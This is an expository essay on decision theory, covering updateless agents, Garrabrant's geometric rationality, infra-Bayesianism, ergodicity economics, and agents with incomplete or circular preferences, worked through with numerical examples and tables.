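In a second example, the AIs differ in their priors. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90 per cent confident in a different combination. Separately, each would try its own combination, because the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their priors would give each combination a probability of 0.45. The expected value of trying either would be only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so it would try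 neither, and the original AIs would therefore refuse to merge. Garrabrant's procedure doesn't help, because it begins with a single prior and the AIs disagree about what that should be.

### Averaging over several utility functions

Garrabrant worked out a ranking that suits the first merger, and he called agents that use it geometrically rational. Such an agent has several utility functions with values between 0 and 1, and a weight for each, with weights that add up to 1. It calculates the expected utility of a lottery under each function, then combines the results in a weighted geometric mean:

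V(L) = (E_L[U₁])^w₁ × (E_L[U₂])^w₂ × …

Here E_L[U₁] is the expected value of the first utility function under lottery L, and w₁ is its weight. With two equally weighted utility functions, V is the square root of the product of their expected values, so the agent can just compare products. An agent with only one utility function maximises expected utility. Garrabrant didn't think this working definition was good enough to be final.

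A geometrically rational agent can violate independence because it first takes ordinary averages over outcomes and then takes a geometric mean over utility functions. An agent that had one utility function and took a geometric mean over outcomes would instead rank lotteries by the expected logarithm of utility. With positive utilities, this is expected utility with a different utility function.

For Dai's two AIs, making paperclips for certain gives expectations of 0.9 and 0, so their product is 0. Tossing a coin gives 0.45 and 0.445, with a product of about 0.2, so the merged AI prefers the coin toss. With weights of 0.3 for the paperclip AI and 0.7 for the staple AI, the best lottery gives paperclips a 30 per cent chance, so the weights can reflect what each AI could have got without the merger.

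Garrabrant's example is a married couple, whom he treats as a single agent. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which he would much prefer to either city and Alice likes about as much as Boston. They think the chance of an offer is 80 per cent, and must decide where to go if he doesn't get one. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following ones fit his story.

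| Prospect | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| California | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.3024 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.276 |
| 75% Boston, 25% Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta. But when they have an 80 per cent chance of California, they prefer Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob is already likely to do very well. California has the same probability in both plans, so this switch violates independence.

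After the offer fails to arrive, a trader could try the usual money pump by charging the couple a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they won't pay, because they still count the worlds in which Bob got the job. He adds that they would act the same way if they had never made a plan. Suppose Bob had the job, the funding vanished overnight, and they thought about Atlanta and Boston only after that. They could ask which policy they would have chosen had they considered the possibility earlier, and follow it. The couple is therefore updateless as well as resolute.

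This agent passes the test because its ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, it applies the ranking to whole policies, and the ranking violates independence among the lotteries those policies yield.

### Why a coin toss can be the best policy

The last row of the table shows another difference from expected utility. If California is out of the question, a 75 per cent chance of Boston and a 25 per cent chance of Atlanta is better than either city for certain. If q is the chance of Boston, the product is

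(0.2 + 0.4q)(0.6 − 0.3q) = 0.12 + 0.18q − 0.12q²,

which is highest when q is 0.75. A list of policies that contained only "go to Boston" and "go to Atlanta" would leave out the best option. Geometrically rational agents therefore need randomised policies, whereas an expected utility maximiser never does better with a coin than with the best of its fixed policies.

The agent with weight p² also gains nothing by tossing a coin. It squares probabilities and adds them, so its value for a mixture is never above the average of its values for the parts. The couple uses a geometric mean, so its value for a mixture is at least the average of its values for the parts, and a mixture can be better than all of them.

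A possible job offer does some of the same work as a coin:

| Chance of California | Best chance of Boston if there is no offer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% or more | 0% |

A couple with this ranking would never move house if it updated after each toss. Suppose there is no job in California and the couple tosses a weighted coin. If the coin comes up Boston, moving there gives the couple 0.18 and tossing again gives it 0.1875, so it tosses again. If the coin comes up Atlanta, it has even more reason to toss again. The couple can answer this argument by judging the policy from before the first toss, as Machina's mother did when her son made a similar argument.

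The couple can randomise its choice by following a policy of choosing Boston if the coin lands one way and Atlanta if it lands the other. One reader objected that agents can't randomise their own actions, because probabilities describe what an agent knows, and an agent with all the information that determines its choice can't also have a 50 per cent chance of choosing otherwise. But the couple doesn't need to be unsure of its choice after observing the coin, because the 75 per cent is a probability in its prior. The objection works only if the couple has to judge the policy again after seeing the coin.

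### Is the couple making a mistake?

Another reader thought that the couple satisfies independence because its utility function can depend on whether the job offer came. "Atlanta, with no offer" and "Atlanta, with an offer" would be different outcomes, and the couple could assign a high utility to the first. Redescribing the outcomes this way does fit the choice with an 80 per cent chance of an offer.

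It stops working if the chance of an offer varies. With a 10 per cent chance, the plan with Boston as the fallback scores 0.192 and the plan with Atlanta scores about 0.160. If no offer comes and the couple has to choose one city or the other, they go to Boston if the chance of an offer was below 25 per cent and to Atlanta if it was above. The facts are the same in every case, so a utility function that depends only on those facts can't rank Boston higher in some cases and Atlanta higher in others. It would also have to depend on how likely the offer had been, and someone who thinks preferences should concern features of the world will not accept that.

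A second objection comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. Suppose a group and each of its members satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. A critic of Garrabrant concluded that only a weighted sum counts as a group's preferences. On this view, the geometric mean is a bargaining procedure, and calling it a kind of rationality causes confusion.

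But Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence, so it can't show that the group should. The couple meets the theorem's other condition. If Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two lotteries, the products are equal, and if both prefer one of them, its product is higher. A weighted sum would give Alice's utility and Bob's fixed relative weights, but the couple's relative weights vary. With an 80 per cent chance of California, and Atlanta as the fallback, a small gain for Alice counts about 2.3 times as much as an equal gain for Bob, compared with about 1.3 times under the best policy without California.

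Garrabrant also asked why a critic who accepts that Bob has preferences should deny that the couple has them. He thinks one person may reasonably treat their own different kinds of preferences the way Alice and Bob treat each other's. But a designer could build a machine that ranks policies by the geometric mean whether or not we call its ranking "preferences".

The same critic argued that Alice and Bob could both do better with side payments. If the offer fell through, they could go to Boston and Bob could compensate Alice. Suppose they can transfer utility one for one. Without California, Boston gives them a total of 0.9 and Atlanta 0.8. If they split the total evenly, Boston scores 0.45², or 0.2025, which is better than the weighted coin. With an 80 per cent chance of California, the expected total is 1.22 with Boston as the fallback and 1.20 with Atlanta, so Boston is again better.

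Garrabrant agreed that if the couple can make such transfers at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities at that rate. He had assumed that they can't, and chose a large, lifelong decision as his example for that reason. So the couple's violation of independence depends on a limit to what Bob can give Alice.

Another reply accepts the aim of fairness but applies it to what actually happens. One reader suggested that the couple should do more for whichever partner has had worse luck, and thought this would restore independence. The simplest version multiplies the partners' utilities within each outcome and then averages over outcomes. This gives the three places fixed utilities of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.3, so the couple always prefers Boston to Atlanta. Someone who finds this version fairer will say that if Bob ends up in Atlanta, having had a chance of living in California doesn't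 make up for it. Garrabrant's couple counts that chance as compensation, because they share out prospects rather than results.

### Agents with more than one prior

Some agents do not maximise expected utility because they have no single prior. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, the agent has a set of priors, works out each policy's expected utility under every prior, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest. When it updates, it keeps track of the value of the branches that did not occur.

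An example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows why the agent needs to do this. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportions. The agent's set contains one prior for each possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60. The agent bets on red or black and wins a prize worth 1 if a ball of that colour is drawn. In one version of the game, it gets nothing if the ball is yellow, and in the other, it gets the prize on yellow whichever bet it made.

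| Bet | Lowest expectation, yellow pays nothing | Lowest expectation, yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |

The agent bets on red in the first version and on black in the second, although in each version both bets pay the same on yellow.

Now suppose that yellow pays, and that the agent can bet after hearing that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions each prior on this news and ignores what it would have won on yellow, its lowest chance of winning is one third with red and zero with black, so it abandons its plan and bets on red. If it instead adds the winnings it expected from yellow under each prior, the table's last column still applies, and it bets on black as planned. The agent can therefore update and still carry out the policy that was best at the start if it keeps the value of the unrealised branch.

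This agent doesn't fit Garrabrant's proposal as he stated it. In his procedure, the prior turns each policy into one lottery. With a set of priors, a bet on black yields a different lottery for each possible mix of balls in the urn, so the agent must rank acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. If someone told the agent how many balls of each colour there were, every bet would yield a single lottery, and the agent would rank these lotteries by expected utility. Its ranking of lotteries with known probabilities therefore satisfies independence. We could extend Garrabrant's proposal by requiring a total preorder over policies, without first converting them into lotteries.

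The agent does resemble the couple in that it may want to randomise, because it evaluates each option in several ways and dislikes doing badly on any of them. Neither a bet on black nor a bet on yellow guarantees it any chance of winning, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives it a one-third chance whatever the urn contains. The agent would not solve Dai's problem with the safe, though. A merged AI that held both priors would see that each guess was almost certainly wrong under one of them, so it would try neither.

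A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* reported that Abram, apparently Abram Demski, was willing in August 2025 to give up both continuity and independence for something closer to infra-Bayesianism. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation. Another reader recommended multiplier preferences as a related family that violates independence. Here an imagined opponent can replace the agent's prior P with another distribution Q, but pays a cost that grows with the distance between them. The agent's value for a policy is the lowest it can be after the opponent's move:

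min over Q of {E_Q[u] + θ × D(Q, P)} = −θ log E_P[exp(−u/θ)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and θ sets the weight of the penalty. The right-hand side rises with the expected value of −exp(−u/θ) under P. An agent with these preferences and a single prior therefore ranks policies exactly as an expected utility maximiser with a more cautious utility function would, so it satisfies independence. Other members of the family can violate independence.

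### Maximising long-run growth

*On The Independence Axiom* offers a further example from ergodicity economics, a research programme led by Ole Peters. The programme starts from the fact that an average over many possible results can differ from what one person gets over time, as in the repeated bet that gains 50 per cent or loses 40 per cent. Peters recommends maximising the rate at which wealth grows over time.

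To find that rate, the agent applies a function to its wealth, chosen so that its average change over time equals its expected change. The function depends on how wealth changes, and *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) gives the two main cases. The function is the logarithm if each gamble multiplies wealth, and wealth itself if each gamble adds or subtracts a sum. In both cases, maximising growth is the same as maximising expected utility with that function as the utility function.

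Peters and Hulme, in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, apply the idea to an investor who chooses how much to stake on a risky asset, with borrowing if necessary. The asset's value has drift μ and volatility σ, and interest is zero. Growth is fastest if the investor stakes μ/σ² times its wealth. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) derives the same optimum and traces this type of reasoning back at least to Latané. An expected utility maximiser with risk aversion η stakes μ/(ησ²) times its wealth. With the values that Peters and Hulme use in their simulation, μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, the results are:

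| Risk aversion η | Stake as a multiple of wealth | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.125 | −3.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0% |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 1.25 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.625 | 2.3% |

Peters and Hulme conclude that most expected utility maximisers end up with less wealth, and so less utility, than an investor who maximises growth. They also say that an expected utility maximiser behaves identically to this investor if its utility function is the one their theory prescribes (the logarithmic row in the table). The investor who maximises growth therefore satisfies independence in this problem.

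*On The Independence Axiom* argues that the violation of independence appears when the type of gamble changes, because the agent then uses a different utility function. A commenter objected that an agent with logarithmic utility for its final wealth would make the same choices in every case. When gambles add small sums, the logarithm is almost linear over the relevant range, so this agent is also nearly risk-neutral.

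The author is right that the theory can disagree with maximising expected log wealth when the sums are large. Suppose an agent with a wealth of 100 can repeatedly toss a fair coin to win 60 or lose 50. The theory recommends accepting, because the average gain is 5 a round. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth after one round refuses, because √(160 × 50) is about 89, which is less than 100. The critic had good reason to doubt that accepting such large gambles serves long-run growth, since an agent that accepts twice has a one in four chance of losing everything.

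However, the growth rule doesn't rank lotteries, so the disagreement isn't a violation of independence. Compare a coin toss that adds 60 or takes away 50 with one that raises wealth by 60 per cent or cuts it by 50 per cent. For an agent with 100, both lead to 160 or 50 after one round. Under the theory, the agent should take the first, which gains 5 on average, and reject the second, which typically shrinks wealth by about 11 per cent a round. If only one round remains and the agent cares only about its final wealth, these are the same lottery. The author accepts that the preference depends on more than the probability distribution over final wealth, and that the agent would have an ordinary utility function if the type of gamble counted as part of the outcome.

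Another commenter argued that the rule is incomplete because no single function suits both types of gamble. The author replied that the agent uses a different function for each. The agent then has to compare a gain of 5 dollars a round with a gain of 5 per cent a round, which are in different units. One reader asked what the agent should do if it doesn't know which type of gamble it will face next. The independence axiom is about mixtures of gambles like this, so we can't say whether the theory violates it without an answer to that question.

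The post also claims that growth maximisation explains why people avoid Ellsberg's unknown probabilities. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth at even odds, and wins with probability p, has a growth rate of

g(p) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

For a fixed f, the formula for the rate is linear in p, so averaging over possible urns gives the same rate as knowing that p is one half. *On The Independence Axiom* instead describes the formula as concave in p, which would make the average lower.

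Experiments can't settle whether such agents are rational, but researchers have tested whether people behave like them. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, exposed participants to different wealth dynamics. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, had criticised an earlier experiment of this type for applying expected utility to each round separately. Participants in that experiment received only a final payment, so expected utility should have been applied to the distribution of final payments that the whole series of choices produced. An updateless agent would also apply it this way.

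Doctor and colleagues argue that expected utility ranks probability distributions and can guide a single choice, without averages over time or over parallel universes. They also give a case where maximising the average growth rate leads to a poor choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a small fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99 per cent a round, and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power of 200,000. B leaves $10 million with a probability above 99.9 per cent, yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's tiny chance of ruin outweighs its likely gains in the average. An agent with logarithmic utility would also choose A. An expected utility maximiser can choose B if its utility function has a lower limit, so that ending up with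 even less than A leaves is hardly any worse.

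## Does an updateless agent need even a total order?

An agent that can't compare a gain of 5 dollars a round with a gain of 5 per cent a round has a gap in its ranking. Garrabrant's procedure requires a total preorder, which must be complete and transitive, so it doesn't cover this agent. But an updateless agent loses little by doing without completeness. Without transitivity, it may have no best policy, though it can still avoid paying for something it could have kept for free.

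### Gaps in the ranking

An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have what Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT, calls a preferential gap. *There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes the two by whether a slight improvement to one option creates a preference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. An agent that is forced to choose can still have them, because it may pick arbitrarily.

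An agent with gaps in its ranking may have no policy that is at least as good as all the others, but it can pick any policy that no other policy beats. For example, if its options are the egg, the egg less a dollar, and the album, it can pick the egg or the album.

A ranking can have gaps and still satisfy independence. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* drops completeness from the axioms of Anscombe and Aumann, a version of expected utility theory that also derives the agent's probabilities. The result is a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another when the first has the higher value under every member of the set. By contrast, the agent with weight p² has a complete ranking that violates independence.

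Thornley discusses a money pump, suggested by the philosopher Ruth Chang, against agents with gaps. The agent has the egg and can give it up for a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it might accept. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it might then take the latter and end up a dollar poorer than if it had kept the egg. But its preferences don't force it to choose this way. Thornley suggests that the agent follow a rule of never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

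The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose it turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to take Z, which would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent wouldn't have turned down X if both remaining options were worse.

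An updateless agent doesn't need this rule. It compares the possible results at the start and rules out the egg less a dollar because it prefers the egg. However, it must choose the same policy each time it works out what to do. Suppose it gives up the egg as part of a policy of getting the album, then runs the procedure again and chooses a policy of keeping the egg. That policy never reaches the second choice, so what it prescribes there doesn't affect its lottery, and it might prescribe taking the egg less a dollar. The agent avoids this if it always resolves ties and gaps in the same way, as Dai's two copies did.

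### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results about agents with incomplete preferences. An agent is invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. Under Petersen's choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent finds the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, then discards any that are worse than another plan that was available earlier. In the egg example, the agent discards the egg less a dollar because it could have kept the egg, which it prefers.

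How much the rule achieves depends on how the agent plans:

- A naive agent, which chooses the best plan afresh at each step, is invulnerable if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards. A predictor that fills a box only if the agent would leave a second box alone after seeing the first one full breaks this condition.
- A sophisticated agent is invulnerable even with such predictors. It needs the second part of the rule, because it can still lose if it looks only at which plans are acceptable now.
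- A resolute agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another from an earlier point of view, so Petersen considers a formal proof unnecessary.

Petersen describes updatelessness as an informal version of resolute choice, so an updateless agent has the easiest case. The results for naive and sophisticated agents apply to gaps in the ranking, not to every violation of independence. The agent with weight p² has no gaps and still loses money if it is naive or sophisticated.

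An agent that refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down might gradually come to act as though its preferences were complete. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows which choices it may face. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it would have been equally willing to walk to the water.

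In a comment on the post, John Wentworth objected that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan at time zero and then behaves as though it had complete preferences. He is right about how the agent behaves while carrying out one plan. But the gap in its preferences still affects what it may do in a new problem, where the mule might go to the water.

Unexpected options do restrict the agent. Suppose it gave up the egg for the album, thinking this was its last choice, and someone then offers it the egg less a dollar in exchange for the album. It has no preference between the two, but under the rule it must refuse. Now suppose more generally that options fall into classes, such as deals for the egg and deals for the album, and that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none from different classes. Petersen proves that, however many choices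 the agent faces, the options it can choose between arbitrarily still include at least one from each class. The agent must rule out the egg less a dollar, but it can still choose freely between the best deal for the egg and the best deal for the album.

### Would the agent close its own gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. They wrote in response to Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept being shut down. In their example, the two of them share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. These are their utilities for three of the toppings:

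| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy as to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni.

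| Policy | Resulting lottery | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept either offer | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy for certain | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both would do better by signing a contract to give up their vetoes. The chance of anchovy stays the same, and the chance of mushroom becomes a chance of pepperoni. If pepperoni were three times as likely to be offered as anchovy, this contract would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one third, the chance of anchovy is again unchanged, and both parties to the contract gain 0.25.

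They conclude that these gaps are unstable and that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising utility. But the pair loses here because it judges each swap separately. An updateless agent that prefers a lottery only when both averages are at least as high, and one is higher, would reject the policy of refusing either offer, because accepting either offer beats it. None of the other three policies beats another, so the agent can pick any of them and keep its gaps. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the commitments in their argument might work better as policies than as fixed preferences.

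Gaps in its preferences can leave an updating agent worse off even when there is nothing to trade. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and the left box also contains a dollar. Statewise maximality permits the agent to take the right box, because however the coin landed, it doesn't prefer what is in the left one. Stochastic dominance requires it to prefer the left box, which offers the same chances of slightly better prizes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* discusses conflicts of this type and defends stochastic dominance. Garrabrant's procedure also favours the left box, because it compares only the lotteries.

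Now suppose the agent can look inside the boxes before choosing. It sees either an egg and a dollar in the left box and an album in the right, or an album and a dollar in the left box and an egg in the right. If it updates, it has no preference in either case, so it might take the right box both times and get an even chance of the egg or the album, with no dollar. An updateless agent that accepts stochastic dominance rules out this policy because always taking the left box gives the same even chance plus a dollar. It can still adopt a policy of always taking the egg or always taking the album.

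### Preferences that run in a circle

Transitivity is harder to give up. Suppose an agent can choose among three policies, each of which leads to one of three equally likely payoffs:

| Policy | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Red | 2, 4 or 9 |
| Green | 1, 6 or 8 |
| Blue | 3, 5 or 7 |

The agent prefers one lottery to another if a draw from the first is more likely than not to be higher than a separate draw from the second. Red beats Green, Green beats Blue, and Blue beats Red, each in five of the nine possible pairs of payoffs. The agent's preferences are complete, but every policy loses to another. If the agent goes down a list of the policies and keeps the better one from each comparison, it ends up with whichever came last.

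Randomising helps this agent. If it chooses Red, Green and Blue with a probability of one third each, the resulting lottery ties with all three and with every mixture of them, so nothing beats it. John von Neumann's theorem on two-player games guarantees an unbeaten mixture for any finite set of policies if the agent compares lotteries this way. An agent with other circular preferences may have no unbeaten mixture.

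*Money-Pump Arguments* has an example with coffee. You can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so you choose the smaller amount to limit your sugar. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you prefer three. Suppose you have a cup with one lump and will receive up to three offers:

1. Pay a penny to keep the cup with one lump and end the offers.
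2. If you refuse, swap it for two lumps and end the offers.
3. If you refuse again, swap it for three lumps.

A sophisticated agent foresees that it would accept three lumps at the last step. It prefers two lumps to three, so it would accept two at the step before. It would also rather pay a penny for one lump than have two, so it pays for the cup it already had.

Gustafsson considers a rule that lets agents with circular preferences choose something. The rule forbids option A only if some option B is better than A and better than everything A is better than. Any of the three amounts of sugar is permissible, but paying a penny for a cup with one lump is not, because the same cup for free meets both conditions. An updating agent that applies this rule at each step can still lose money in other sequences of choices, after the free cup is no longer available. An updateless agent applies the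 rule once to the whole set of policies, so it never pays.

A commenter on the post on subagents similarly argued that an agent that decides on a whole plan beforehand won't go round its preference loop several times, because that is strictly worse than stopping earlier. But the commenter wasn't sure how the agent would choose a plan. Another commenter replied that such an agent can't be maximising the expected utility of the things it trades. Late in a sequence it would refuse to pay a penny to swap two lumps for one, even though it would prefer one lump minus a penny to two lumps in a direct choice.

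Planning therefore protects agents with circular preferences from money pumps, but it doesn't determine which policy they should follow, because whichever one they pick, they would prefer another.

Acyclicity, a weaker condition than transitivity, prevents this. Strict preferences are acyclic if they never run in a circle. If an agent with such preferences starts with any policy and keeps switching to one that beats its current policy, it never returns to a policy it has left. So if there are finitely many policies, it must reach one that no other beats.

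Acyclicity still allows some odd preferences. Suppose you are indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. Starting with three lumps, you might swap them for two and then for one. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but you end up with a cup you like less than the first. Petersen assumes a stronger condition, under which no cycle of preferences and indifferences may contain a strict preference. An agent meets this condition exactly when its ranking can be extended to a total preorder without reversing any of its preferences. An updateless agent with finitely many policies doesn't need the stronger condition to find an unbeaten policy. In this example, it would choose two lumps or three and keep to that choice.

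### One decision, with nothing to be consistent with

In the 2022 discussion, Vladimir Nesov argued that an updateless agent needs only a top choice, because choosing a policy is its only decision. One could reply that an agent might face different sets of options, and that its choices from them should fit a single order. But if the agent has a prior over which set it will face, its choices from all of them are parts of one policy. Suppose a mother has a treat and three children, Ann, Ben and Cat. Two of the children, picked at random, will be at home. She ranks lotteries by the smallest chance that any child has of getting the treat.

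| Who is at home | A policy that favours Ann, then Ben | A policy with equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | Ann | Ann |
| Ben and Cat | Ben | Ben |
| Ann and Cat | Ann | Cat |
| Chances for Ann, Ben and Cat | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

The mother's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, and she follows the policy with equal chances. She therefore chooses Ann over Ben, Ben over Cat, and Cat over Ann, and someone who watched her might conclude that her preferences are circular. But her choices after different observations don't have to fit one order, for the same reason that an updateless agent needn't accept separability.

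The example supports Nesov's claim about choices after different observations, but the mother also needed a way to compare her eight policies, and only her ranking of lotteries made the one with equal chances best. If an agent had no preferences beyond its top choice, we couldn't say it had chosen badly, even if its policy lost money in every possible case. An agent that has time to examine only a thousand of its million policies also needs to know which of the thousand is best, even though its top choice may not be among them.

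Nesov saw this weakness himself. He thought some kind of coherence belongs in any decision theory, though he wasn't sure which kind, and he took this as a reason to look for something other than pure updatelessness. In his view, expected utility theory wrongly assumes updating, and updatelessness lacks a concept of coherence. While both are incomplete, neither can be used to refute the other, so he considered expected utility no more of a mistake than updatelessness.

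### Fitting a utility function to one choice

If an agent makes only one choice, we can almost always describe it as maximising expected utility. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the agent can randomise among its policies. Any mixture of two available lotteries is then also available, so the available lotteries form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the agent's chosen lottery L* lies on the boundary of this set, a flat surface touches the set at L* and leaves all of it on one side. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives a number u(x) for each outcome x, such that

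Σ L*(x) u(x) ≥ Σ L(x) u(x)

for every available lottery L. The agent's choice therefore maximises the expectation of u. If the agent prefers more money to less, its choice always lies on the boundary, because otherwise it could move some probability from a smaller sum to a larger one. If its ranking is smooth, the local utility function at L* is one function that fits.

The complete class theorem from statistics uses the same geometry to fit probabilities. In *Complete Class*, Abram Demski (2018) considers an agent that doesn't know which of several worlds is real. A decision rule assigns an action to every observation, so it is a policy. It is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. By the theorem, if there are finitely many worlds and actions, every admissible rule maximises expected utility under some prior.

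One of Demski's examples has two worlds and four actions. Three of the actions are worth (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1) in the two worlds, and each dominates the fourth. Neither (1, 10) nor (10, 1) is better than (2, 2) in both worlds, but (2, 2) is not optimal under any prior. The theorem still holds because the agent can toss a fair coin between (1, 10) and (10, 1) and average 5.5 in each world, which makes (2, 2) inadmissible.

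The fitted prior need not be the agent's own. In counterfactual mugging, refusing to pay leaves the agent with 100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while paying leaves it with 0 on heads and 10,100 on tails. Refusing is therefore admissible, and it maximises the expected balance under any prior that gives tails a probability of at most 1/101. But an agent that refuses because it looks only at the worst outcome may know that the coin is fair. We could instead keep the fair coin and fit utilities to the refusal. If 0 has utility 0, a balance of 10,100 can then have at most twice the utility of a balance of 100.

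Some fitted priors also assign zero probability to a possible outcome. In a comment, jessicata described a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of zero and is scored by squared error. No other forecast does as well if the coin lands tails, so this one is admissible, but only someone certain of tails would make it. Demski had claimed that a fitting prior without such certainties always exists, and corrected the post.

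The theorem doesn't show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated policies. As Thornley points out, it assumes that the agent's preferences over actions in each set of circumstances are already complete and transitive. The standard version also assumes that a randomised rule's value in each world is its average result there. Demski sketches a way to avoid this second assumption by treating each result of a coin toss as a separate world, and suggests that admissibility then implies independence, because an agent that violated independence could switch to a rule that is better in some worlds and worse in none.

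This works when A and B are single outcomes, because replacing B with a better A improves every world where the agent would have received B. It fails when A and B are lotteries. In the draw from 100 tickets, A is $1 million for certain, and B is a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If every result is a separate world, B is better in some worlds and worse in others, so neither choice dominates. The agent with weight p² takes the million when the fixed prize is $1 million and gambles when the fixed prize is nothing. This pattern violates independence, but both choices are admissible.

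Each of these choices, taken alone, fits some utility function. If getting nothing has utility 0, taking the million maximises expected utility when $5 million is worth at most 1.1 times as much as $1 million, and gambling does when it is worth at least 1.1 times as much. Both choices are permissible only at exactly 1.1, where an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent in both cases, but the agent with weight p² isn't indifferent in either.

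Demski applies the same geometry to groups by replacing worlds with people. Any choice that can't be improved for one member without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. jessicata replied that a weighted sum can rationalise the choice, but the group needn't have used one to make it. The group might, for example, use Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of its members' gains. We can afterwards find weights that fit the result, but no fixed weights would reliably have produced it. Demski largely agreed.

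Garrabrant's couple, Alice and Bob, also maximise a product. We can fit a weighted sum to their best policy by dividing each partner's utility by the expected utility that partner gets under the policy. Without California, Bob's weight is 1/0.5 and Alice's is 1/0.375. With an 80 per cent chance of California, Bob's is 1/0.84 and Alice's is 1/0.36.

| Situation | Weight for Bob | Weight for Alice | Fitted utility of Atlanta | Fitted utility of Boston |
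|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of California | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80 per cent chance of California | 1.19 | 2.78 | 1.90 | 1.55 |

Without California, the two cities have the same fitted utility, so the couple's best policy, a 75 per cent chance of Boston, ties with every other mixture in the weighted sum. With California, Atlanta has the higher fitted utility as the fallback. A single function that gave the cities equal utility would permit both choices, but the couple strictly prefer each one to the alternatives. If a single function ranked Atlanta above Boston, going to Atlanta for certain would maximise it when there was no chance of California.
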